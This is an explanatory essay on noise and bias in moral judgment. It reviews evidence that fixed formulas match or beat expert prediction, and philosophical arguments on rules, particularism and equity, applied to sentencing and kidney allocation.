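# Can consistent algorithmic moral judgment outperform noisy human judgment?

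## What noise in moral judgment is and what a consistent rule removes

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Two judges may give the same offender different sentences, and so may one judge on different days. A fixed rule does not vary like this, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts. Such rules have matched or beaten expert judgment in prediction for decades. Researchers disagree about whether that result carries over to moral decisions, such as who goes to jail or who gets an organ transplant, where there are no agreed right answers.

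One such decision comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Two patients need the one available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has waited 5 years, has one elderly dependent, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years of life, has waited 3 years, has no dependents, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. Participants recruited online saw this pair up to twenty times over two weeks. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the list of features to make the repeats harder to spot.

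Patient A got 52.9% of all the answers and Patient B 47.1%, so people disagreed with one another about as much as they could. Most people's own answers also varied. Only 15 of the fifty or so participants picked the same patient every time, and four came close to an even split. Misclicks explain little of this, since the software asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, though, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

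### Three kinds of noise, and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made "noise" the common name for this variation with their 2021 book of that title. Their definition counts only unwanted variation as noise. Variation in medical diagnosis is clearly unwanted because, as Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, if two doctors diagnose the same patient differently, at least one of them is wrong. When Nesterak asked Kahneman where variation is welcome, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gave the example of film reviewing.

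The kidney answers fall somewhere in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the experiment with 404 participants, and they argue that people can change their answers for different reasons. Some get tired or stop paying attention. Others may still be working out what they think, and a considered change of mind is not noise in the sense defined above. We can't tell which of these happened from a record of someone's choices alone.

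Noise comes in three kinds. Level noise is variation in how harsh judges are overall. If Judge X gives a robber 4 years and a fraudster 6, while Judge Y gives them 6 and 8, the judges agree on how much worse the fraud is, but Y is harsher. Pattern noise arises because judges weigh the features of cases differently. If X gives the robber 4 years and the fraudster 8, while Y gives them 8 and 4, the judges' averages are identical, but each defendant's sentence doubles or halves depending on who hears the case. Occasion noise is variation within a single judge, who gives the robber 4 years on Monday but would have given 6 on Friday.

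Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, follow the book in treating occasion noise as the temporary part of pattern noise. Keeping the two separate is useful for moral questions, because people who disagree with each other may all have thought carefully, while someone who contradicts themselves without noticing has a problem by their own standards.

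*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) suggests that noise in sentencing comes mostly from judges disagreeing about particular defendants, rather than from some judges being harsher overall (level noise). Fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced defendants from identical files, and in one case from the extortion and racketeering category, the prison terms ranged from 3 to 20 years. Almost all of the judges were harsher than their colleagues on some defendants and milder on others, so retiring the harshest judges would have changed little. Because each judge saw each file only once, the experiment can't separate a judge's settled views from their mood that day.

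A researcher can isolate occasion noise only by showing one person the same case twice. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami did this with English magistrates, sending them bail cases that included seven duplicates with only the name changed. More than two-thirds of the magistrates contradicted themselves at least once, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*.

Bias, by contrast, is error that leans the same way on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*: a scale that reads too high on average is biased, and a scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it is noisy. Prejudice against a group is one source of bias in this statistical sense, but it doesn't always produce it. In their example, some of a company's recruiters favor men and others favor women.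 These errors can cancel in the average, so the company may show no bias overall, but it will still make many bad hires. Wrongly hiring one applicant does not help another who was wrongly rejected.

### The back of the target

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein open *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with an example from a shooting arcade, where four teams fire five shots each. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B's shots are also tightly clustered but sit off to one side, as if the gunsight were bent. Team C's shots scatter widely around the center, and Team D's scatter widely around a point that is off center. If the targets are turned over so that only the holes are visible, a viewer can still see that Teams C and D are noisy but can't tell whether Team A or Team B is better.

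This makes noise convenient to study, since a researcher can measure it without knowing the right answer. It also means that a fixed rule scores perfectly on this measure whether or not its answers are right. Boerstler and colleagues wrote such a rule as a benchmark to compare people with. It gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer and breaks ties by elderly dependents, then years of life gained, then obesity, then working hours. In the case above, it always picks Patient A, but an equally consistent version with years of life gained moved to the top would always pick Patient B.

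A deeper worry is that the target picture assumes there is a correct answer to aim at. *Book Review* (2021), published on the economist John Kay's website, describes the central argument of *Noise* as the claim that decision problems have correct answers which fallible people miss. Kahneman and colleagues allow that the true answer may be "unknown or even unknowable", but this still assumes that one exists. If some moral questions have no single right answer, or have several acceptable ones, people may disagree because they are aiming at different things, and it would be a mistake to count all of their disagreement as error.

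### The error equation

Grant the bull's-eye for now, because the mathematics needs one. The equation that ties bias and noise together is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each judgment and the right answer. Bias is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly how far a typical judgment falls from the group's average. Each error is the sum of the group's average error and the individual judgment's departure from the group average. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because departures above and below the average cancel. Mean squared error therefore equals bias squared plus noise squared. In his conversation with Nesterak, Kahneman called the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important.

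Suppose the right sentence for some offense is 5 years, and half the judges give 4 years and half give 8. Their average is 6, so their bias is 1 year. Each judge is 2 years away from that average, so their noise is 2 years. We can compare these judges with two rules that each give everyone convicted of this offense the same sentence.

| Who decides | Sentence given | Bias (years) | Noise (years) | Mean squared error |
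|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | half give 4, half give 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Rule A | always 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Rule B | always 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Rule A beats the judges even though its bias is twice theirs. Rule B is exactly as consistent as Rule A and does much worse than the judges. The break-even point is a bias of √5, or about 2.2 years. So a consistent rule wins only if its own bias is small enough, and how small depends on how noisy and how biased the people are. (A rule that always gave 6 years, the judges' own average, would score 1. It would keep all of their bias and remove only the noise.)

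A rule can make large errors and still match or outperform human judges if they are as noisy as some experiments suggest. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which two randomly chosen federal judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average over the same case, when the mean sentence was 7 years. If sentences for a case follow a bell curve, a gap of 3.5 years corresponds to noise of about 3.1 years. A rule could then be 3 years wrong about a typical defendant and still score at least as well as the judges, even if they had no bias. This is a strong argument for rules if the scoring method is sound, but the result may also be a reason to examine that method more closely.

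Rule A's advantage depends on squaring the errors, which gives large errors extra weight. If we average the sizes of the errors instead, the judges in the table score 2 (half are off by 1 year and half by 3) and Rule A also scores 2, so its advantage disappears. The equation also treats a year too many as being as bad as a year too few. Many people think it is worse to punish too much than too little and would want a different formula, so choosing how to score errors is already a moral decision.

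A rule can also have no bias on average and still be wrong in every case. If half of the defendants deserve 2-year sentences and half deserve 8-year sentences, a rule that gives everyone 5 years has no noise and no average bias, but every sentence is wrong by 3 years. The equation therefore has to be applied to each case separately, using the rule's bias in that case. Otherwise, a rule that ignores relevant differences between people will look much better than it is.

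### What kind of algorithm

A judgment is mechanical when a fixed, repeatable procedure combines the facts of a case, and holistic (or "clinical" in the older literature) when a person combines them in their head. People now use "algorithm" for almost any mechanical method, including systems that differ a good deal in how consistent they are.

The simplest consistent rule is a checklist or formula. Kahneman's example is the Apgar score, in which hospital staff rate a newborn on five signs and add up the points. He says it removes noise among physicians "almost perfectly". Some noise remains because the checklist fixes how the facts are combined but people still record them, so two nurses may score the same baby's muscle tone differently. Court files have the same problem. Partridge and Eldridge gave all their judges identical files, but they point out that in real life probation officers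 react differently to similar facts, which adds disparity that a sentencing formula would not remove, because it arises before a judge reads the file.

A statistical model trained on outcomes gets its weights from data. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Sunstein describes such a model for bail. Its builders used information that judges have at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal history, to predict who would fail to return to court or commit a crime. Until it is retrained, a model like this gives the same output for the same inputs. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein says that algorithms eliminate noise and so prevent unequal treatment, but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs, or the outcome they predict, already reflect it. Arrest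 records are an obvious concern because they depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language, need not be consistent. It builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities, usually with some randomness in choosing among the likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Even with the randomness switched off, a change of wording or order can reverse the verdict while the facts stay the same, which is called a framing effect. The argument that machines have no noise because they have no moods therefore holds for a checklist or a frozen statistical model, but not for a language model.

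### Predictions and values

Moral decisions also differ in how much they depend on prediction. In some American jurisdictions, Sunstein notes, the decision to release a defendant before trial depends only on whether the defendant will flee. That question is hard and has heavy moral consequences, but it is a question of fact, and researchers can eventually learn the answer for defendants whom judges release. They never learn whether those kept in jail would have fled, which complicates the comparison between judges and algorithms. Still, in cases like this researchers can measure a rule's bias as well as its noise, and check whether the bias is small enough.

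The kidney case also involves predictions. Doctors could be right or wrong that Patient B would gain 20 years, and records of earlier transplants would help them. But even if every number in the two patients' descriptions were correct, people would still disagree about whether ten extra years of life for B outweigh A's two extra years of waiting and the elderly relative who depends on A, and no later event would settle the disagreement. A rule for allocating kidneys can have zero noise, which everyone can verify, but its bias remains a matter of moral argument.

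Most real decisions mix prediction with value judgment. Even with a perfect forecast of who will flee or reoffend, a court would still have to decide how much risk justifies locking someone up. In Blog of the APA, Sunstein leaves the balance between less crime and fewer people in jail as a political choice. Sentencing depends more on value judgment. Dlugos and colleagues use it as their example of an "evaluative" judgment, one with no true value to compare it with, because the judge tries to match the punishment to the seriousness of the crime. But a judge who adds two years because the offender seems dangerous is also making a prediction, which can turn out to be wrong.

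## The case for consistent rules

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tested a simple way to predict who would succeed on parole. He checked the records of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons for 21 facts, including the crime, the sentence, the person's age and the number of previous offenses. He then counted the favorable and unfavorable facts, weighting them equally. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The count produced a prediction for everyone, while the psychiatrists left a sizable share of cases undecided, which may have made their results look better if they skipped the hard ones.

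The psychologist Paul Meehl made contests between experts and formulas famous in a 1954 book. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, extended his work, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw on both. They think experts are good at noticing what matters about a case but bad at combining those observations, so a fixed formula will usually do at least as well. Dawes thought this made formulas ethically superior for important social decisions, since the experts' extra mistakes harm the people affected.

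### The record

By 1954, Meehl had found about twenty comparisons of formulas with experts, and the formulas matched or beat the experts in essentially all of them. In a 1943 comparison, counselors predicted new students' college grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high school grades did about as well as the counselors for women and better for men. In a 1941 comparison, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for 45%, even though the staff probably had some influence on how the outcomes were recorded.

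By the 1990s there were many more of these studies, and Grove and Meehl summarize a meta-analysis of 136 of them. The meta-analysis included any study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health, with results for at least one human method and one mechanical method. Both methods had to predict for the same people, so that neither got the easier cases. They also had to use the same information, or one had to use part of what the other had. The formula never had more information than the experts, and in most of the studies it had less. Studies also had to report how accurate each method was, not just that the two did not differ significantly.

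The studies contained 617 comparisons in all, often several per study, so the researchers took each study's median difference as its result. They counted a study as favoring either side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Sixty-four studies favored the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favored the experts. The eight had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information. The experts' experience and training made little difference.

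The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the formulas had an average advantage of about 10%. Experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, which is some evidence against the view that meeting a person gives human judgment an advantage.

Almost half of these studies were ties, though, so the evidence shows that experts rarely beat the formula, not that they usually lose to it. Grove and Meehl give the ties to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding a case by staff conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

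More recent evidence from medicine is more favorable to the experts. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with models that predict how patients will fare. They looked first at discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will have some outcome from those who won't. The usual score is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The median score was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the clinicians.

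These figures are hard to reconcile with 8 wins in 136. Part of the gap may arise because Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted separate comparisons, and one study could supply many of them. They also rated 39 of the 41 studies as at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results in either direction. The review is too weak to overturn the older finding, but it makes "experts almost never win" look like too strong a claim about medicine.

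The models did better on calibration, though only four studies compared it. A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the outcome. Calibration matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If a court detains everyone above a certain risk of fleeing and the estimated risks are all too high, it will detain too many people, even if the model ranks the defendants perfectly.

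### Why formulas do well

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, the psychologist Goldberg (1970) found a way to separate what an expert knows from how consistently the expert applies it. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality test scores whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that person's ratings from the same scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the formula's and the psychologist's judgments with those diagnoses.

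The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from in 25 of the 29 cases. This remained true for most of them when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. An imitation of an expert can therefore be better than the expert. The equation behind this result is

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the truth, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis. G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best weighted sum, and Rₛ is how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own formula. C measures any skill that a weighted sum can't capture, such as spotting an informative combination of scores.

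For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, and their sum is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The formula is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is G × Rₑ, or 0.31. Replacing the psychologist with the formula adds 0.07 through consistency but loses the 0.05 that came from real insight.

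Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) connect Rₛ with what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call occasion noise. The match is imperfect, because departing from the formula for a good reason also lowers a psychologist's Rₛ. The bad departures slightly outweighed the good ones in Goldberg's data. An expert with more insight or less occasion noise would beat the formula.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, and the average did better (0.35) than the typical formula. Averaging also cancels noise, so a fixed rule is not the only way to remove it, but it takes less work than having 29 people judge every patient.

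Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, then asked whether the expert's weights mattered. He and Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five data sets. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favor. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation with the truth.

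| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

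The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both, so the experts' weights added little. The experts' contribution was to choose the factors and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction takes little more than choosing the right factors and adding them up.

Different weightings mostly produce similar rankings, so exact weights matter less than they seem to, and far less than whether each factor counts in the right direction. If two unrelated factors count 2 to 1 in one formula and 1 to 2 in another, the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.80.

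Dawes's best illustration of the division of labor between experts and formulas is a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined the biopsies, recorded a series of features and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

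Yu and Kuncel (2020) tested consistency more directly in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*. They used three sets of old records, covering 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance. Yu and Kuncel replaced the psychologists' overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, using random positive weights. In one version they used the same weights for every candidate, and in the other they drew new weights for each. They ran each version 10,000 times.

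The psychologists' overall ratings correlated with job performance at 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 in the three samples. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate averaged 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24, and beat the psychologists in 77% of runs in the first sample and in every run in the other two. When the weights changed from candidate to candidate, with no other difference, the average correlations fell by about half, to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12.

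The experiment gives less evidence about why the psychologists did badly. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to score each psychologist separately, so they pooled between 23 and 30 psychologists in each sample. A psychologist who always puts leadership first is consistent, but will look erratic when pooled with colleagues who put communication first. The result therefore mixes pattern noise with occasion noise. Which kind of noise caused the poor results matters little for hiring, but it might matter for a moral question, because a settled difference in priorities may be a difference in values.

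### Decisions with no outcome to check

Every study above compared predictions with a known outcome, such as whether a parolee succeeded, what grades a student got or what diagnosis a patient had. Some of these outcomes were themselves human judgments, such as a supervisor's rating, but everyone agreed that the predictions should match them. No study of this kind has shown that a formula gives more just sentences than a judge, because there is no record of just sentences to compare either with.

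Goldberg proposed his method specifically for cases where nobody knows the outcomes, and tested it where they were known only because he had no other way to score it. He thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. This seems fair for noise, since fatigue presumably impairs moral judgment as well as diagnosis. Choosing the factors is harder. Dawes's random formulas worked because the researchers knew that higher test scores were a good sign, but in the kidney case people disagree about whether a patient's ability to work should count at all.

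Dawes does describe one success with a question of values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The aims were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and not endanger bystanders, and ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh the aims, so Hammond and Adelman weighed them equally. The bullet that scored highest was better at stopping attackers than the one in use and less likely to injure. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

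This is a good argument for separating facts from values, but the policymakers were lucky that the new bullet beat the old one on every aim, so nobody had to give anything up. When two patients need one kidney, one of them goes without under any rule, and equal weights are no more neutral than other weights.

### Like cases alike

One argument for rules in moral decisions is that two people who did the same thing in the same circumstances should get the same punishment, whatever the right punishment is. In the 1974 sentencing experiment, one judge gave 3 years and another gave 20 on the same file. Someone with no opinion about the right sentence can still object to a 17-year difference that depends on which judge gets the case.

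Unequal sentences aren't justified by the fact that courts often assign judges at random, so that everyone runs the same risk. A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate something that can't be divided, such as a single kidney. Prison terms are not scarce in this way, and a court could give defendants in similar cases the same sentence.

Sunstein applies this argument to government in general. Officials who prosecute and decide cases for public agencies can be biased as well as noisy. He thinks algorithms can reduce some of the bias too, because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. Despite his warning about discrimination, he considers a well-built algorithm a promising way to eliminate it.

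Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, add that we should compare algorithms with the human officials we have. Those officials share the opacity and bias that critics find in algorithms, and they also get tired, forget things and defer to the group. Coglianese and Lai want officials to show, case by case, that an algorithm would improve on current practice, and they do not conclude that agencies should automate everything.

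A written rule is also easier to challenge. In *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a notebook entry first posted in 2004, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that even if risk formulas are no fairer or more accurate than a judge's reasoning, they are more explicit and public, so voters can see them and demand changes. This is less true of a secret or very complicated model than of a points system printed in a statute.

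Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics are relevant to individual cases, despite the common objection that justice is owed to individuals. They imagine a dictator who makes a prisoner play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one loaded with a single live round in six chambers and the other with five. The prisoner is a unique individual who will play only once, but nobody would call the odds irrelevant. Grove and Meehl do concede that choosing which facts to include is a real difficulty, because the same person belongs to many groups with different odds. Meehl's chance of dying within the year, for example, was one figure for men of 75 and another for men of 75 with a damaged heart valve.

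The fairness argument has the same difficulty. A rule treats two people alike when they match on the facts it uses, and someone has to decide that those are the right facts. The kidney rule described earlier counts elderly dependents but not children, so it would treat a patient with three small children the same as a patient with none if they matched on everything else. A rule can also be consistent by being equally harsh to everyone. The fairness argument therefore establishes that noise is unfair to the people it affects, and it gives a reason to prefer a rule to a judge when the two are otherwise about equally good, but it can't establish that they are equally good.

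People now make the same argument for AI judges. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 article in which Zoe McCallum argues that AI knows the law thoroughly and that the time of day does not affect its judgments. But a language model can still be inconsistent for reasons other than mood.

### Fitting principles to noisy intuitions

Fairness is one argument for uniform rules. The economist Robin Hanson argues that simple, uniform principles are also more likely to be right, by analogy with how statisticians fit curves to scattered data. Suppose someone's gut feeling is that thefts of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 deserve 2, 5, 3 and 6 months in jail. The straight line that best fits these answers gives 6.5 months for a theft of $5,000. A cubic curve can pass through all four answers exactly, but it gives 24 months, because it also fits the random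 errors in those feelings. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the noisier the data, the simpler the curve they prefer.

In his essay *Minimal Morality*, Hanson says we should treat moral intuitions the same way. They change with the framing of the question and differ greatly within and between cultures, which suggests to him that they contain a lot of error. Philosophers who try to fit a principle to every intuition about a narrow set of cases are then fitting noise. If the errors are very large, we should trust only the simplest pattern, which he takes to be that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds. This leads him to something close to economic efficiency as a moral standard.

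In *Why Health Is Not Special*, Hanson (2002) makes an earlier, more cautious version of the argument about medical ethics. He starts from the widespread feeling that the usual rules of policy do not apply to health. He argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. He says this might lead to a very general principle such as utilitarianism, but need not.

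The argument works only if people's errors are largely independent, so that their judgments scatter around the truth and a simple principle can run through the middle. If everyone in the example were 10 months too harsh about every theft, the straight line would be 10 months too high. Moral errors are often shared. The psychologist Joshua Greene warns that moral training may simply reinforce the differences between groups. People who grow up with the same prejudice will agree with each other, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that they are right.

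A simple principle can still correct a shared error if the error affects only some cases. In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Audrey Powers gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who held both that we must never treat people merely as means and that husbands were superior to their wives. The principle does not support the second view, which Powers compares to an extra term added to a formula to match the opinions of the day. Someone who had kept the principle and rejected the exception would have been right about marriage two centuries early. But this works because the principle came from cases that people had judged correctly. If a prejudice affects most of the cases, the simplest summary of them will include it.

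Hanson also needs a principle of the right form, just as a straight line fits a real curve badly however noisy the data are. He drew his own pattern from cases like picking up a dropped pencil or scratching an itch, and one reader objected that these are hardly moral cases. We can learn little from them about what to do when one person's gain is another's loss, as in the cases that courts and hospitals have to decide.

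We could avoid choosing a form by judging each new case like the most similar old ones, as statisticians sometimes do when they don't know what shape a curve should have. Courts do something close to this with precedent. In *Nonparametric Ethics*, an online discussion of Hanson's essay, one participant in the debate over this option pointed out that we already need moral views to say which cases are similar. A killing in self-defense resembles a murder in most physical respects, but we treat them differently because we think the reason for the killing is important.

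Another reader of Hanson's essay objected that there can be no error without a right answer. One reply in the online discussion was that we can look for the moral preferences people share, without assuming a truth beyond them. That would answer the objection, but the method could then no longer correct a prejudice that everyone shares, because the prejudice would count as part of the right answer.

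The standard way to decide how simple a statistical curve should be is to set some data aside, fit several curves to the rest and keep the one that best predicts the data set aside. Powers doubts that this can be done in ethics. A forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but there is no similar check on whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. We could set some intuitions aside and test a principle on those, but they may contain the same errors as the rest. Powers shares Hanson's worry about overfitting but gives simplicity a much smaller role than Hanson does, as a tiebreaker between principles that are otherwise equally good.

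## The case for human discretion

Hanson suspects that most exceptions to a simple moral principle are errors. Aristotle thought that even a good law needs exceptions, and that nobody can write them all down in advance. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he points out that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers therefore choose what is right in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in others. Aristotle doesn't blame them, because he thinks the errors come from the variety of human affairs. When the wording of a law gives the wrong result, a just judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if they had known about the case. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

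Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* (in *The Complete Aristotle*) that a lifetime would be too short to list all the kinds and sizes of weapon that can wound someone. So a law about armed assault has to use broad terms, and a man who hits someone while wearing a ring may then count as armed.

Equity lets a judge depart from a rule only where the lawmaker would have wanted an exception, not wherever the judge dislikes the law. The rule still settles ordinary cases. Exceptions arise in what psychologists call broken-leg cases, where the rule leaves out a rare but decisive fact. But judges can disagree about what a lawmaker would have wanted, and some will find far too many exceptions. Aristotle's argument shows that a perfect judge would do better than any general rule, but we need empirical evidence to tell whether real officials improve on a rule when they override it.

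### Reasons that change direction

Aristotle thought that rules hold for the most part. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral thinking needs them at all, a view called particularism. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, considers the view "wrong and bad" but gives the main reasons for its appeal: the best moral decisions often come from sensitive people who pay close attention to the details of a case, and nobody has yet produced a plausible list of strictly ranked moral rules.

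In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy argues that a fact that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, and that is usually a reason to do it, but not if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody. The fact that something is illegal is normally a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

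A formula that gives humor a fixed weight can't account for how its moral value changes with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, which may be better or worse for being funny depending on the context. Suppose a formula for scoring remarks adds 1 point for humor. This works among friends, but at a funeral the humor makes the remark worse. Subtracting 5 points from every remark made at a funeral wouldn't help, because a joke would still score 1 point higher than an otherwise equal serious remark. Changing the weight for humor to −1 would give the right result at the funeral but the wrong one among friends.

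If moral reasons often work this way, the success of simple formulas in prediction may not carry over to moral judgment. Even Dawes's formulas with random weights required each factor to count in a fixed direction, and particularists deny that moral considerations do.

The obvious reply is to add a term for the combination of humor and funerals:

score = funny − 2 × funny × funeral

Each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, so a joke now scores 1 among friends and −1 at a funeral, while a serious remark scores 0 at both. Philosophers such as Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the same reply about moral principles. Reasons may depend on context, but this dependence can follow rules. McKeever and Ridge suggest that Kant thought so too, since he arguably held that making someone happy counts in favor of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

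The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that machines can't exercise moral judgment because nobody can reduce it to a list of principles. They draw on John McDowell, who thought that however subtle the list, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) replies that a machine can learn from examples without a list. Today's language models give verdicts on cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but they lack the guaranteed consistency that made rules attractive.

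Dancy's first answer to the idea of adding more conditions is that the additions have no obvious end. A promise is a reason to do what you promised, unless the act is immoral, or someone forced you to promise, and so on. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a defendant can combine in more than a million ways, most of which will never have come before a court. Anyone who builds a model has to assume that most combinations don't need special treatment. That assumption works well for predicting grades, but particularists dispute it for moral questions.

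His other answer is that a full list of conditions is not itself a reason. For example, you should keep a promise because you made it. The fact that nobody forced you allows the promise to count, but it isn't a second reason to keep it. He may be right about what reasons are, but that doesn't show that a model with all the right conditions would produce a wrong verdict.

People would also struggle to learn so many combinations. McKeever and Ridge argue that nobody could reliably judge new cases unless a limited number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Experienced judges who feel that they just see the answer may still be following rules, as fluent speakers are when they just see that a sentence is ungrammatical. Some philosophers think this argument exaggerates how reliable wise people are in unfamiliar cases. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the rules behind good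 moral judgment may be too complicated for anyone to write down, or for a model to learn from the available cases.

Particularism does not justify most of the noise described earlier. Both sides agree that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. The judges in the 1974 sentencing experiment read identical files and still disagreed widely, which should trouble someone who believes in close attention to the particular case as much as someone who believes in rules.

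Particularism may even make noise and bias harder to detect, since a judge can always find some difference between this defendant and the last one. Dancy accepts that it is reasonable to worry about people who make exceptions in their own favor. The same worry applies to judges who make exceptions for defendants they like.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have to decide how much discretion to leave to officials. A legal rule settles in advance what people must do, such as driving no faster than 55 miles per hour. A standard states a general requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves officials to decide what it means in each case.

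A speed limit of 55 penalizes a driver who does 60 on an empty road with a badly injured passenger, and it permits another to do 54 in thick fog. Good rules take work to write because lawmakers have to anticipate cases. People who know exactly where the line is can also behave badly just inside it. But once a rule exists, it is easy to apply, and drivers know what they are allowed to do.

A standard can give the right answer about both drivers. However, each case has to be argued, drivers can't be sure in advance what a court will call reasonable, and two judges may disagree. In the error equation, a rule mainly adds bias in the cases it fits badly, while a standard mainly adds noise. Rules therefore make most sense when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

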